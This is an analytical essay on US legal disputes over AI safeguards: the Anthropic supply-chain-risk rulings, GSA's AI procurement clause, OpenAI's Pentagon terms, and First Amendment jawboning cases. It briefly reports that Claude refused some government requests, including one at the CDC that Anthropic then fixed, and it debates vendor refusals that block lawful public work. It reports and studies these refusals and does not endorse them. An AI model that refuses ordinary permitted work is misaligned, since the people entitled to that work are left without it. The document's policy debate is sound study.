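The D.C. Circuit had favored the government from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. The order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), already described a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus for the designation.

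The same panel upheld the designation in September, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the words cover only hostile acts, because they follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". But Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without bad intent, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes him as writing that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

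The government had also dropped its claim before this court that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. One refusal described in the California case occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

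Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. When a list of specific terms ends in a general one, courts often read the general term in light of the others. She therefore limited "otherwise manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even a lawful one enforced in good faith.

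The text gives each side some support. The list also includes "extract data", which a supplier can do without malice, and this supports Katsas's reading. Henderson has the better argument about consequences, because every AI developer shapes its model through training. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, then nearly every model the government could buy qualifies, and the statute does little to limit whom officials can exclude. The National Law Review gives a more ordinary example, in which a software company becomes a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer that does not pay.

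Katsas also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure would work. He thought the Pentagon could choose a "clean break" instead of reviewing its uses of Claude one system at a time. He doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination would have, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

### His answer to the speech claim

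The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered a serious penalty but found "no causal connection" between the two, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Katsas attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the "all lawful uses" term. He pointed out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal after the company published articles calling for limits.

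On due process, he answered that Anthropic could respond after the designation, given the need to act quickly. The majority noted that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It also reasoned that a chance to respond beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticizes the ruling and notes a tension in it. The majority apparently considered Anthropic's stated concern about the government's "AI-first" strategy significant. If a company's opinion of government policy is part of the evidence that it poses a risk, it is harder to argue that its speech played no role.

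### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts applied different statutes, and their readings are compatible, so both could survive on appeal. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary that might subvert a system, while Katsas had to decide whether any person might manipulate a product. The National Law Review reports that Katsas called it reasonable for Lin to conclude that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but considered motive irrelevant under the newer law.

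The two rulings do conflict on the Constitution, because the First Amendment applies in the same way under either statute. Hegseth made both designations at the same time, after the same negotiations, and the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Katsas thought the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating after Anthropic had criticized it showed that the criticism was not the problem. Lin thought it showed that the government was content with Anthropic as a supplier and wanted to punish the company publicly before making a deal. They also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had time to hear from Anthropic first.

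The rulings conflict partly because the judges reviewed different measures. The contract dispute plausibly explains the § 4713 designation, which covers products the Pentagon buys directly or through its contractors, but it does not explain the other measures well. Anthropic's refusal to permit autonomous weapons gave the Treasury no reason to stop using Claude and gave military suppliers no reason to stop buying it for their own offices. Those wider measures are the best evidence that officials wanted to punish the company, and Lin reviewed them but Katsas did not. A third court could reasonably uphold the narrower exclusion as a buyer's decision and strike down everything else as retaliation. It would still have to disagree with Lin about the § 3252 designation, which she also found retaliatory.

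### Where the litigation stands

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process decisions.

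Supporters including the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians urged the D.C. Circuit to grant Anthropic's request for a full-court rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, although a dissent and a conflicting ruling elsewhere improve the odds.

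In California, the government appealed the March order to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. That court paused the appeal to wait for the Washington case, and the appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary order, so the appeal may have little left to decide. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling, but the Clearinghouse lists only the earlier appeal. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin on the speech claim, two appeals courts would disagree, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

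Until then both rulings stand. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and the military's suppliers can buy it for their own business. Contractors may have to stop using it in Pentagon work if their contracts include the standard clause that enforces the 2018 law. The clause covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review says it is unclear whether this includes, for example, a contractor's accounting software that runs on Claude, and expects some companies to remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question.

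### What a buyer may do about safeguards

The two courts agree that the government may decline a model because of its safeguards, just as it may decline one that is too expensive or too slow. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendor, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract.

The courts agree in principle that the government may not punish a company for speaking about its safeguards, but they disagree about whether that happened. A developer in Anthropic's position can therefore lose the sale and still explain publicly why it refused. Its protection from retaliation depends on proving the government's motive, and the evidence before Judge Lin was unusually good. Officials who wrote only a routine memo about contract terms and posted nothing on social media would be much harder to sue successfully, whatever their real reasons.

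The size of the penalty matters as much as its legality. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defense-related customers and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. A large company with fast-growing sales could absorb these losses, but a smaller developer might drop its safeguards as soon as an official mentioned the possibility of similar measures.

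Lin's ruling does not keep Anthropic's safeguards in place for military use. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns, so the Pentagon could buy what it wanted elsewhere. One supplier's limit lasts only while the buyer has no good alternative or the other suppliers insist on it too.

The broad reading of § 4713 could also help a government that wanted stricter safety. If any power to alter a model's behavior is a supply chain risk, officials could exclude a developer that refused to let them test for hidden behavior, without a new statute or proof of bad intent. They would have a better case than the Pentagon had against Anthropic, since an undisclosed function is close to what Congress was worried about. But the same reading would let another administration exclude a developer for having safeguards.

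### Whether safeguards are themselves expression

Neither ruling settles whether a safeguard trained into a model is protected speech. Lin protected what Anthropic said about its limits, both in public and to Hegseth in person. She did not decide Anthropic's argument that the government discriminated against it because of its viewpoint. FIRE, which contends that a developer's choices in training a model are expression, supported Anthropic in a joint filing with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026).

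The answer probably depends on the kind of safeguard. A usage policy is a contract term that limits what a customer does with a product, as a rental agreement may forbid racing the car. Both limits Anthropic defended were usage policies, so the case was a poor test of the larger question. A refusal that the developer trains into the model has a better claim to First Amendment protection, at least if it enforces a written policy like the moderation guidelines in *Moody*.

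Anthropic's own explanations could support either side of the question of whether its limits are protected speech. It told the Pentagon that removing them would "contradict our deeply held values", which sounds like a belief the government cannot force a company to abandon. But Amodei also wrote that the proposals came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave". That makes the limits engineering advice, and courts rarely treat a product's safety margin as speech. Developers will often have both reasons, and the engineering reason may persuade customers better but help less in a First Amendment case.

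Whether a model's refusals are expression would matter little for ordinary purchases, because an agency may specify a model without certain refusals either way. It would matter if the government used compulsion, as Hegseth threatened to do with the Defense Production Act. If refusals are expression, an order to retrain a model without them would be compelled speech, and the government would probably have to pass strict scrutiny.

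The same protection would help a developer that objected to a law requiring safeguards. If Salib is right that AI output is not protected, governments could require models to refuse weapons instructions or order developers to remove those refusals.

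## Contract clauses that forbid AI safeguards and clauses that require them

On March 6, 2026, three days after Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar demand for civilian agency contracts. Its draft clause would have let the government use any AI system it bought for "any lawful Government purpose" and would have stopped vendors from enforcing their own limits. GSA dropped both terms in June, after vendors and advocacy groups objected. Officials can also use contract clauses to require safeguards, and several have tried or proposed this.

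### The March draft

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a program of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that GSA planned to add its proposed AI clause to all new and existing schedule contracts and at first gave companies two weeks to comment.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required a vendor to grant the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the system for any lawful purpose during the contract. The system could not refuse to produce an output because of the "discretionary policies" of the vendor or of the company that made the model. Vendors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. The clause overrode any conflicting company usage policy, so under a GSA contract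 Anthropic could not have kept its ban on mass surveillance of Americans, at least where the surveillance was legal.

GSA did not want safeguards to block an agency's work, but the same draft also protected some of them. A vendor had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened a model's "safety guardrails". The vendor also had to give agencies a way to oversee the system and intervene, with a summary of the steps between a request and its answer.

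If a vendor's model refused a lawful request, the agency could suspend the system until the vendor fixed the problem. The draft charged vendors for decommissioning only if they breached the Unbiased AI Principles, so a forbidden refusal alone would not have led to that charge. The False Claims Act was a bigger threat. Tillipman (2026) points out in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that the Act allows triple damages and rewards whistleblowers, who would probably sue the company holding the contract instead of the developer that controls the model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision, even though it bought the service on click-through terms it could not negotiate.

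For a particular order, the draft allowed an agency and a vendor to revise the license and the ban on refusals. A cautious agency could have kept a vendor's safeguards this way, but Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard terms.

### Which refusals the clause would have removed

Developers train some refusals into a model and add others through the system prompt or filters. The exemption for retraining suggests that GSA meant to target the prompts and filters, but Tillipman notes that the sources of a refusal can't always be cleanly separated. A vendor might not know which of its model's refusals breached the contract.

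The draft also did not distinguish between refusals by their purpose. Some protect a company's reputation, and agencies would lose little without them. Others block medical or legal questions because the model often gets them wrong. Tillipman argues that removing those refusals would make it harder to meet the draft's separate requirement that answers be truthful. The draft did not specify who would bear the loss if a vendor relaxed a safeguard and an agency then relied on a confidently wrong answer.

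The draft would have limited how a company could meet the third sample requirement, that a model refuse to give instructions for mass-casualty weapons. The company could have kept a refusal trained into the weights, but it would have had to remove a filter that caught requests the training missed if the filter rested only on company policy and the agency's request was lawful. That might be sensible for a biodefense laboratory, but the draft applied to every civilian buyer of AI through GSA.

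A safeguard required by statute would probably have survived, because the vendor would have been obeying the law rather than exercising its own discretion. Laws that directly require safeguards could therefore protect them from a buyer who wants them removed, as long as no federal rule overrides those laws.

### The objections and the government's case

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI policy, objected mainly to the word "lawful". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) describes three uses that it considers legal but that developers' policies restrict:

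- An agency could build psychological profiles of people applying for disability benefits, and use them to find those most likely to give up an appeal.
- Law enforcement could combine public posts and communications metadata to map a person's behavior, without a warrant.
- Agencies could continuously monitor their employees' messages and social media for signs of disloyalty.

ARI added that each administration decides for itself what is lawful, and that these interpretations tend to expand. It cited the Obama administration's surveillance and drone strikes, which went on for years before courts meaningfully reviewed them. ARI also argued that AI would leave courts and Congress less time to intervene. Human staff take months to carry out a legally doubtful policy, but an agency using AI could finish in days, and people would lose their benefits before a judge ruled.

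CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC (2026), four civil liberties groups, predicted "the worst of both worlds", in which vendors removed safeguards and responsible companies stopped selling to the government. They also warned that the draft's privacy rules could stop a vendor from noticing that its system was malfunctioning, because the rules protect confidentiality by letting the vendor's staff read government data only when strictly necessary.

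Industry groups worried more about commercial terms. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) asked GSA to clarify the draft's ban on foreign AI components, strengthen contractors' intellectual property rights and drop requirements that vendors could not feasibly meet. BSA also echoed ARI's worry that the clause could speed up harms in government work, according to Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks* (2026). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, whose members include Google, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, warned that the terms could conflict with federal purchasing rules and put vendors off (MeriTalk's *GSA’s Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector*). Under those rules, agencies are generally supposed to buy commercial products on the terms other customers get.

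The draft clause did not explain the ban on refusals. It extended to civilian purchases the rule in Hegseth's January memo, which called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and treated slow adoption as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Supporters can argue that a software company should not be able to veto a lawful use, because agencies answer to Congress, courts and voters and the company does not. Tillipman defends the draft as a whole on the more practical ground that few agencies have the expertise to negotiate AI contracts, so a strong standard clause may be their only protection.

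The democratic argument is persuasive when a model declines ordinary public work because its maker finds the subject awkward. It is weaker for ARI's examples, which Congress has never considered because they were impractical before AI. Those uses are legal because Congress has made no decision about them, and the vendor's policy may be the only limit anyone has deliberately set.

### What OpenAI accepted from the Pentagon

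OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) contrasts Anthropic, which wanted explicit prohibitions, with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today", but it has not published the full agreement.

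On March 2, after a backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment on X. It provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". According to OpenAI, the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

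The two companies' limits sound alike, but different people get to interpret them. Under OpenAI's terms, the Pentagon first decides what the law allows. The word "intentionally" gives the Pentagon more room, because Tillipman notes that an analysis could produce information about particular Americans as a by-product of another task. If OpenAI disagreed with the Pentagon's reading, it could usually seek a remedy only after the Pentagon had acted.

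OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. It runs the model on its own cloud servers, controls the filters and monitoring, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It can block a request when it is made, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But a filter that blocks a lawful request would seem to breach the "any lawful use" term, and the published language does not settle whether the filter or the term prevails. Altman has told employees he hopes OpenAI's models will be good enough that the government tolerates the safeguards "even if our safety stack annoys them." He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

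### The clause that took effect

GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and published a new draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new draft dropped both the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. The government could use a model only for the purposes set out in the contract or order, and only with its commercially available features. An agency would also have to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for bias and charging the vendor for decommissioning, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

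GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. The final clause appears to have kept the June deletions. A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the groups that had opposed the March terms, called it "a significant improvement", as Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports. The analyst, Quinn Anex-Ries, still saw some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", because an administration could read the new duty to prioritize accuracy and objectivity broadly. Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was more concerned that the clause lets agencies test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without making clear what that means. The clause changed in other ways too:

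| | March draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities in general | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
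| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Up to 25% of the order's value |

The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). But if it no longer grants a license for every lawful use, an ordinary usage policy would conflict with little in it. An agency could get much the same effect as that license by defining an order's purpose very broadly, though the vendor could decline the order.

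GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which changes its purchasing rules without the usual rulemaking. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA planned to include it in the schedule program's November 6 update (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). GSA has promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, so the terms could change again. Companies and advocacy groups persuaded GSA to make these revisions without any court involvement, and GSA could reverse them in the same way.

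### Clauses that require safety

Several safety terms remain in the GSA clause. Besides giving notice of weakened safeguards, a vendor must provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and intervention, and report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours, with daily updates until they are resolved (MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). It must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. The government may run its own safety tests, but the vendor supplies most of the evidence. These terms mainly protect the government as a customer. They do not stop a developer from weakening its public model, although it may have to tell GSA if the same change affects the government's version.

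The Biden administration had tried a more demanding approach. The White House budget office's memo M-24-18, issued in September 2024, set rules for buying AI responsibly, the strictest of them for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to get enough documentation from vendors to assess and monitor those systems, and their contracts had to provide for reports of serious incidents. The buying agency did the checking, and the memo relied mainly on ordinary contract remedies, such as withholding payment or ending the contract. It applied to solicitations issued from late March 2025, but the Trump administration replaced it on April 3, less than two weeks later. Vendors hardly had time to sign a contract under it, so there is almost no evidence from it about whether such terms work.

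California Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, signed in March 2026, directed state departments to develop certifications in which AI companies seeking state contracts would explain their safeguards against misuse, including illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Like the federal software attestation, a certification relies first on the company's own account, but a company that knowingly lied could face a suit under the state's version of the False Claims Act. The order also directed the state to make its own assessment of federal supply chain risk designations, so that a company in Anthropic's position would not automatically lose state business.

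ARI, which had opposed the removal of safeguards in April, proposed in May that the federal government make safety review a condition of its contracts. A developer that declined the review would lose federal sales but could still sell to everyone else. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, is better placed to do the review than the agency making the purchase. An agency that buys a chatbot to answer benefits questions cannot tell whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen. A review of the purchased model alone would be easy to defend in court. Extending it to every model that a vendor develops would need clearer authority than the Procurement Act, which several appeals courts read narrowly.

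In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report recommending that the government bar Chinese AI models from federal contract work. Such a rule would apply to contractors that build their tools on those models, even if the Chinese developers sell nothing to the government. GSA's March draft would have banned all foreign AI components, including open-source ones, but GSA retreated after vendors objected. The final clause requires contractors to "maximize" their use of American systems. Prime contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to subcontractors for fully open models, whose makers publish their code and data, but FedScoop reports that models with only published weights get no such exception. This affects the Chinese models that American companies have adopted, because developers often publish the weights without the training data.

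A ban on a named group of models is simple to write but may be hard to check, because a contractor can download a model, train it further and run it on its own servers under another name. Agencies would probably depend on the contractor's word, backed by False Claims Act penalties for lying. A model's nationality also doesn't show whether it is safe, since an American or a Chinese model could be harmless or could help someone build a weapon.

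### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate" for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her first objection is that a contract binds only the parties who signed it, whereas a statute covers everyone it describes. OpenAI's limit on surveillance, for example, does not apply to xAI. A developer's limits may also change when its model reaches the government through another company's software.

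When contract terms are secret, the public cannot know whether a promised limit is enforceable. OpenAI called its arrangement an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying its legal form. Reports suggest that many military AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the government's standard contracting rulebook. Under these agreements, the usual procedures for contract disputes apply only if the parties include them. Public debate changed OpenAI's terms, but it took place on social media after the company had signed.

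Enforcement is weaker still, because the party that wants to use the system usually also interprets the limits. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that objects must generally keep working and claim money later. It might be able to end the agreement, but by then the government may already have done what the vendor objected to. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running for the military if Anthropic had withdrawn it.

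Her examples concern vendors that try to restrain the government, but much of the argument also applies when the government imposes safety terms on vendors. Only the buying agency can enforce those terms, and it may care more about keeping a useful system than about punishing a breach. Agencies kept buying Grok after outside groups complained that it violated the neutrality order. Members of the public would suffer most if a dangerous model escaped, but they can't enforce the terms because they aren't parties to the contract.

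Such clauses are also hard to draft. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, observes that ambiguity tolerable in a policy statement is unworkable in a contract clause, because a vendor must price the clause and an official must apply it. Her example is "government usage context", a term GSA left undefined in its June draft although it helped determine what vendors could do with information about how agencies use AI. She proposed a test for the term, and the final clause defines it in a very similar way. "Safe" would be much harder to define than usage data.

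### Whether federal terms spread to the market

The usual reply is that federal terms spread beyond federal contracts. Tillipman herself expects other agencies to copy the GSA clause, which could appear in contracts worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Once a developer has set up a testing program or a reporting system for one large customer, extending it to others costs little. Other buyers, such as banks and hospitals, can then ask for the same terms without writing their own.

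Energy Star is a good precedent for procurement conditions that spread to the wider market. In 1993 Bill Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use, and the label became common on machines sold to everyone. The condition was cheap to meet, and manufacturers had little reason to build a wasteful version for other customers. A requirement to document a model's known risks is similar, but if a requirement makes a model less useful, the developer can limit that change to the government's copy.

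The GSA clause is evidence that government purchasing has limited power to set standards for the AI market. Between March and September, GSA moved its terms toward what vendors already offered. It dropped the refusal ban and the outright ban on foreign components, and it capped vendors' liability. Purchasing can still spread a standard that the market is nearly ready to accept, and it could also spread the removal of safeguards. If the March draft had succeeded, developers might have built a less restricted version for the government and later offered it to other large customers.

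### When a developer would rather lose the contract

A condition works only if a developer would rather accept it than lose the sale. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, and more than $30 billion in April. The agreement was therefore worth at most about 0.7% of annualized revenue in February and 0.3% in April.

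These figures cover only one agreement, and Anthropic had other defense customers. They are also annualized, meaning the company projected a recent period's sales over a full year. They are still good enough to show how large a cost the agreement could justify. The example below uses $30 billion in total revenue and $100 million from the government, and assumes that half of each extra dollar of sales is profit.

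| Condition | Assumed cost to the developer | Federal income it would protect | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests and a report on the government's copy | $10 million in expenses | $50 million in profit | Accept |
| Tests and reports on every model | $60 million in expenses | $50 million in profit | Refuse |
| Stricter refusals in every model, which drive away 1% of commercial sales | $300 million in revenue | $100 million in revenue | Refuse |
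| A review that delays a major release by 30 days | About $250 million in revenue | $100 million in revenue | Refuse |

The last row assumes that the new model would raise annual sales by 10%, or $3 billion, and that sales lost during the delay never come back. On those assumptions, a delay of about 12 days costs as much as the agreement brings in. If customers buy later instead, the developer can tolerate a longer delay. In the third row, the developer breaks even if it loses 0.3% of commercial sales, a share too small for most companies to predict.

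The cost of the first two conditions depends on what a developer already does. Large developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish many of the results, so a contract that required only that might cost them a few million dollars. They would accept it, but it would change little. The conditions would matter more for a developer that skips such tests and wants federal business.

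A company may accept a bad bargain for reasons other than immediate revenue. OpenAI and xAI sold their models to civilian agencies for $1 or less, so they were clearly after something else, such as larger contracts later or familiarity among federal staff. Accepting can also provoke opposition from employees and users. After OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store.

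A company has more reason to accept the government's conditions if officials threaten more than the contract. If the government's measures cost Anthropic $3 billion in 2026, in line with its own estimate, the loss would be 30 times the annual value of the agreement. A company that considered only revenue would accept every condition in the table to avoid that loss. But the pressure came largely from officials telling other agencies and military suppliers to stop using Claude, which Judge Lin found unlawful.

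Smaller vendors have much less choice. Suppose a company sells a document tool built on another developer's model and earns $30 million of its $40 million in revenue from federal agencies. It would accept almost any clause, since losing its federal contracts would probably put it out of business. But it cannot test the underlying model thoroughly, change its training or delay its release. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the company can only switch suppliers or sign a promise it has no way to keep.

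## When official persuasion becomes unlawful coercion: Bantam Books, Vullo and Murthy

Officials can also press a developer that has no federal contract to lose. They can call or write to its executives, or criticize the company at a press conference, to seek a change that no law requires. Most such requests are lawful, and many are useful. A health agency that finds a chatbot giving dangerous advice about a drug ought to tell the company. But the First Amendment bars officials from backing a request with a threat in order to suppress speech. The Supreme Court set that limit in Bantam Books in 1963 and confirmed it in Vullo in May 2024. A month later, its decision in Murthy made the limit hard to enforce for anyone except the company that received the threat.

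### Rhode Island's lists of objectionable books

In the 1950s many Americans blamed lurid books, comics and films for juvenile crime. States could rarely ban them, because the First Amendment protects all but a narrow category of obscene material. Rhode Island's legislature set up a commission on the problem in 1956, and its members found it easier to send sellers lists of publications they had voted unsuitable for readers under 18. The lists named 106 titles in all.

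In her 2026 article *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier describes how the commission worded its notices. It thanked the recipients for their cooperation and told them that the police had the same list and that the attorney general would act for it "in case of non-compliance". Police officers sometimes called a few days later to ask what the recipient had done. Sellers almost always pulled the titles.

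A distributor and four publishers sued, but Rhode Island's highest court found no restraint. The court reasoned that the commission could not prosecute and that a distributor who ignored the commission risked only a trial, in which the distributor could show that the books were not obscene.

The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan considered the commission's aim and how distributors understood it. "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", he wrote. He described a "system of informal censorship" that worked as a prior restraint without the safeguards of a criminal trial. A distributor has little at stake in any one title, so it will give up a lawful book to avoid a prosecution. The Court therefore did not ask whether any of the listed books was obscene.

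Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He thought distributors could defend themselves in court, and that doing so was one of the "painful obligations of citizenship". The majority accepted that officials may warn a seller informally that it risks breaking a valid law, if they genuinely mean to help it comply. The commission had not done that. It never explained its objections to a title, so distributors could not judge whether those objections had a legal basis.

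### New York's regulator and the NRA

The Supreme Court did not return to the subject for six decades, until *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the pressure was less direct. Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. When a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, she was already investigating insurers over Carry Guard, a policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members in violation of state law.

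According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo then told executives of one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if the company stopped providing NRA-branded insurance. In April she sent guidance letters to insurers and banks, urging them to review their ties to the NRA and mentioning "reputational risks". Governor Andrew Cuomo made a similar appeal the same day. The insurers under investigation gave up all NRA-branded policies, and the NRA alleged that several banks withdrew bids for its business.

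The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, dismissed the claim. It found the letters even-handed and saw nothing improper in a regulator enforcing the law against companies that had broken it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may not do indirectly what she may not do directly, and so may not coerce a private party into punishing or suppressing speech for her. A plaintiff has to show that the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action, and that the official acted to punish or suppress speech.

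Vullo's offer of leniency did not help her case, because the Constitution, Sotomayor wrote, does not distinguish between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other ...". It also did not help her that the insurers had broken the law or that insurance is not speech. Sotomayor considered pressure on an intermediary especially worrying, since an insurer cares less about the NRA's message than the NRA does and will give way sooner. An official who wanted an AI model offline could put the same pressure on the cloud company that runs it or the website that hosts its weights.

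The case reached the justices before trial, so they assumed the NRA's account was true and did not decide whether Vullo had done any of this.

### How judges tell a request from a threat

Sotomayor treated a list of four factors from the lower courts as useful but not exhaustive, and no single factor decides a case:

- the official's wording and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient;
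- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

These factors leave courts room to find coercion even when an official is polite, if the context implies a threat. In an older case, a Staten Island borough president wrote to a company whose billboards carried a religious group's anti-gay message. He called the message unwelcome and reminded the company of the "substantial economic benefits" it earned from billboards in the borough. He named no penalty and had no direct power over the company, but the Second Circuit let the group's suit proceed because a jury could find an implied threat.

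Courts have disagreed more about the official's authority. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had written to Amazon about a book containing what she considered COVID-19 misinformation, reasoning that one senator could not use the government's power against the company. The same year the Fifth Circuit found FBI requests coercive even though they were not plainly threatening, largely because the FBI is a law enforcement agency. Lakier thinks both courts gave too much weight to the official's position. She reads *Vullo* to mean that a committee chair who can call a hearing or cut funding may be able to coerce, while an FBI agent who merely passes on information may not.

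A recipient's reaction is evidence of a threat, but the recipient's account of that reaction may be unreliable. The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, pressed two credit card companies to stop processing payments for Backpage.com, a classified-ads site that he linked to sex trafficking. His staff warned that he would hold a press conference about the companies' role. Executives denied that he had coerced them, although employees of one company had compared his conduct to blackmail. The Seventh Circuit ruled against the sheriff despite the executives' denials.

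*Playboy* and *Penthouse* lost on the fourth factor, consequences, in the D.C. Circuit in 1991. A Justice Department commission had told 7-Eleven and other retailers that a witness had identified them as distributors of pornography, and invited them to respond before it published its report. 7-Eleven and others stopped selling the magazines. The court found no violation because the commission had not threatened prosecution and had no power to prosecute. The decision could matter to an AI developer because companies often sue federal officials in Washington.

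Lakier argues that *Vullo* undermines the 1991 ruling and others like it, which asked whether officials had used enough force to overwhelm the recipient. She reads the decision as categorically barring officials from trying to suppress speech by threatening harm or promising a benefit, however small. On her reading, the rule applies even if the attempt fails or the speech turns out to be unprotected. She thinks this rule is necessary because companies that carry other people's speech give in so easily. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission circulated a list of 22 songs with supposedly drug-oriented lyrics, and radio stations across the country dropped them within weeks.

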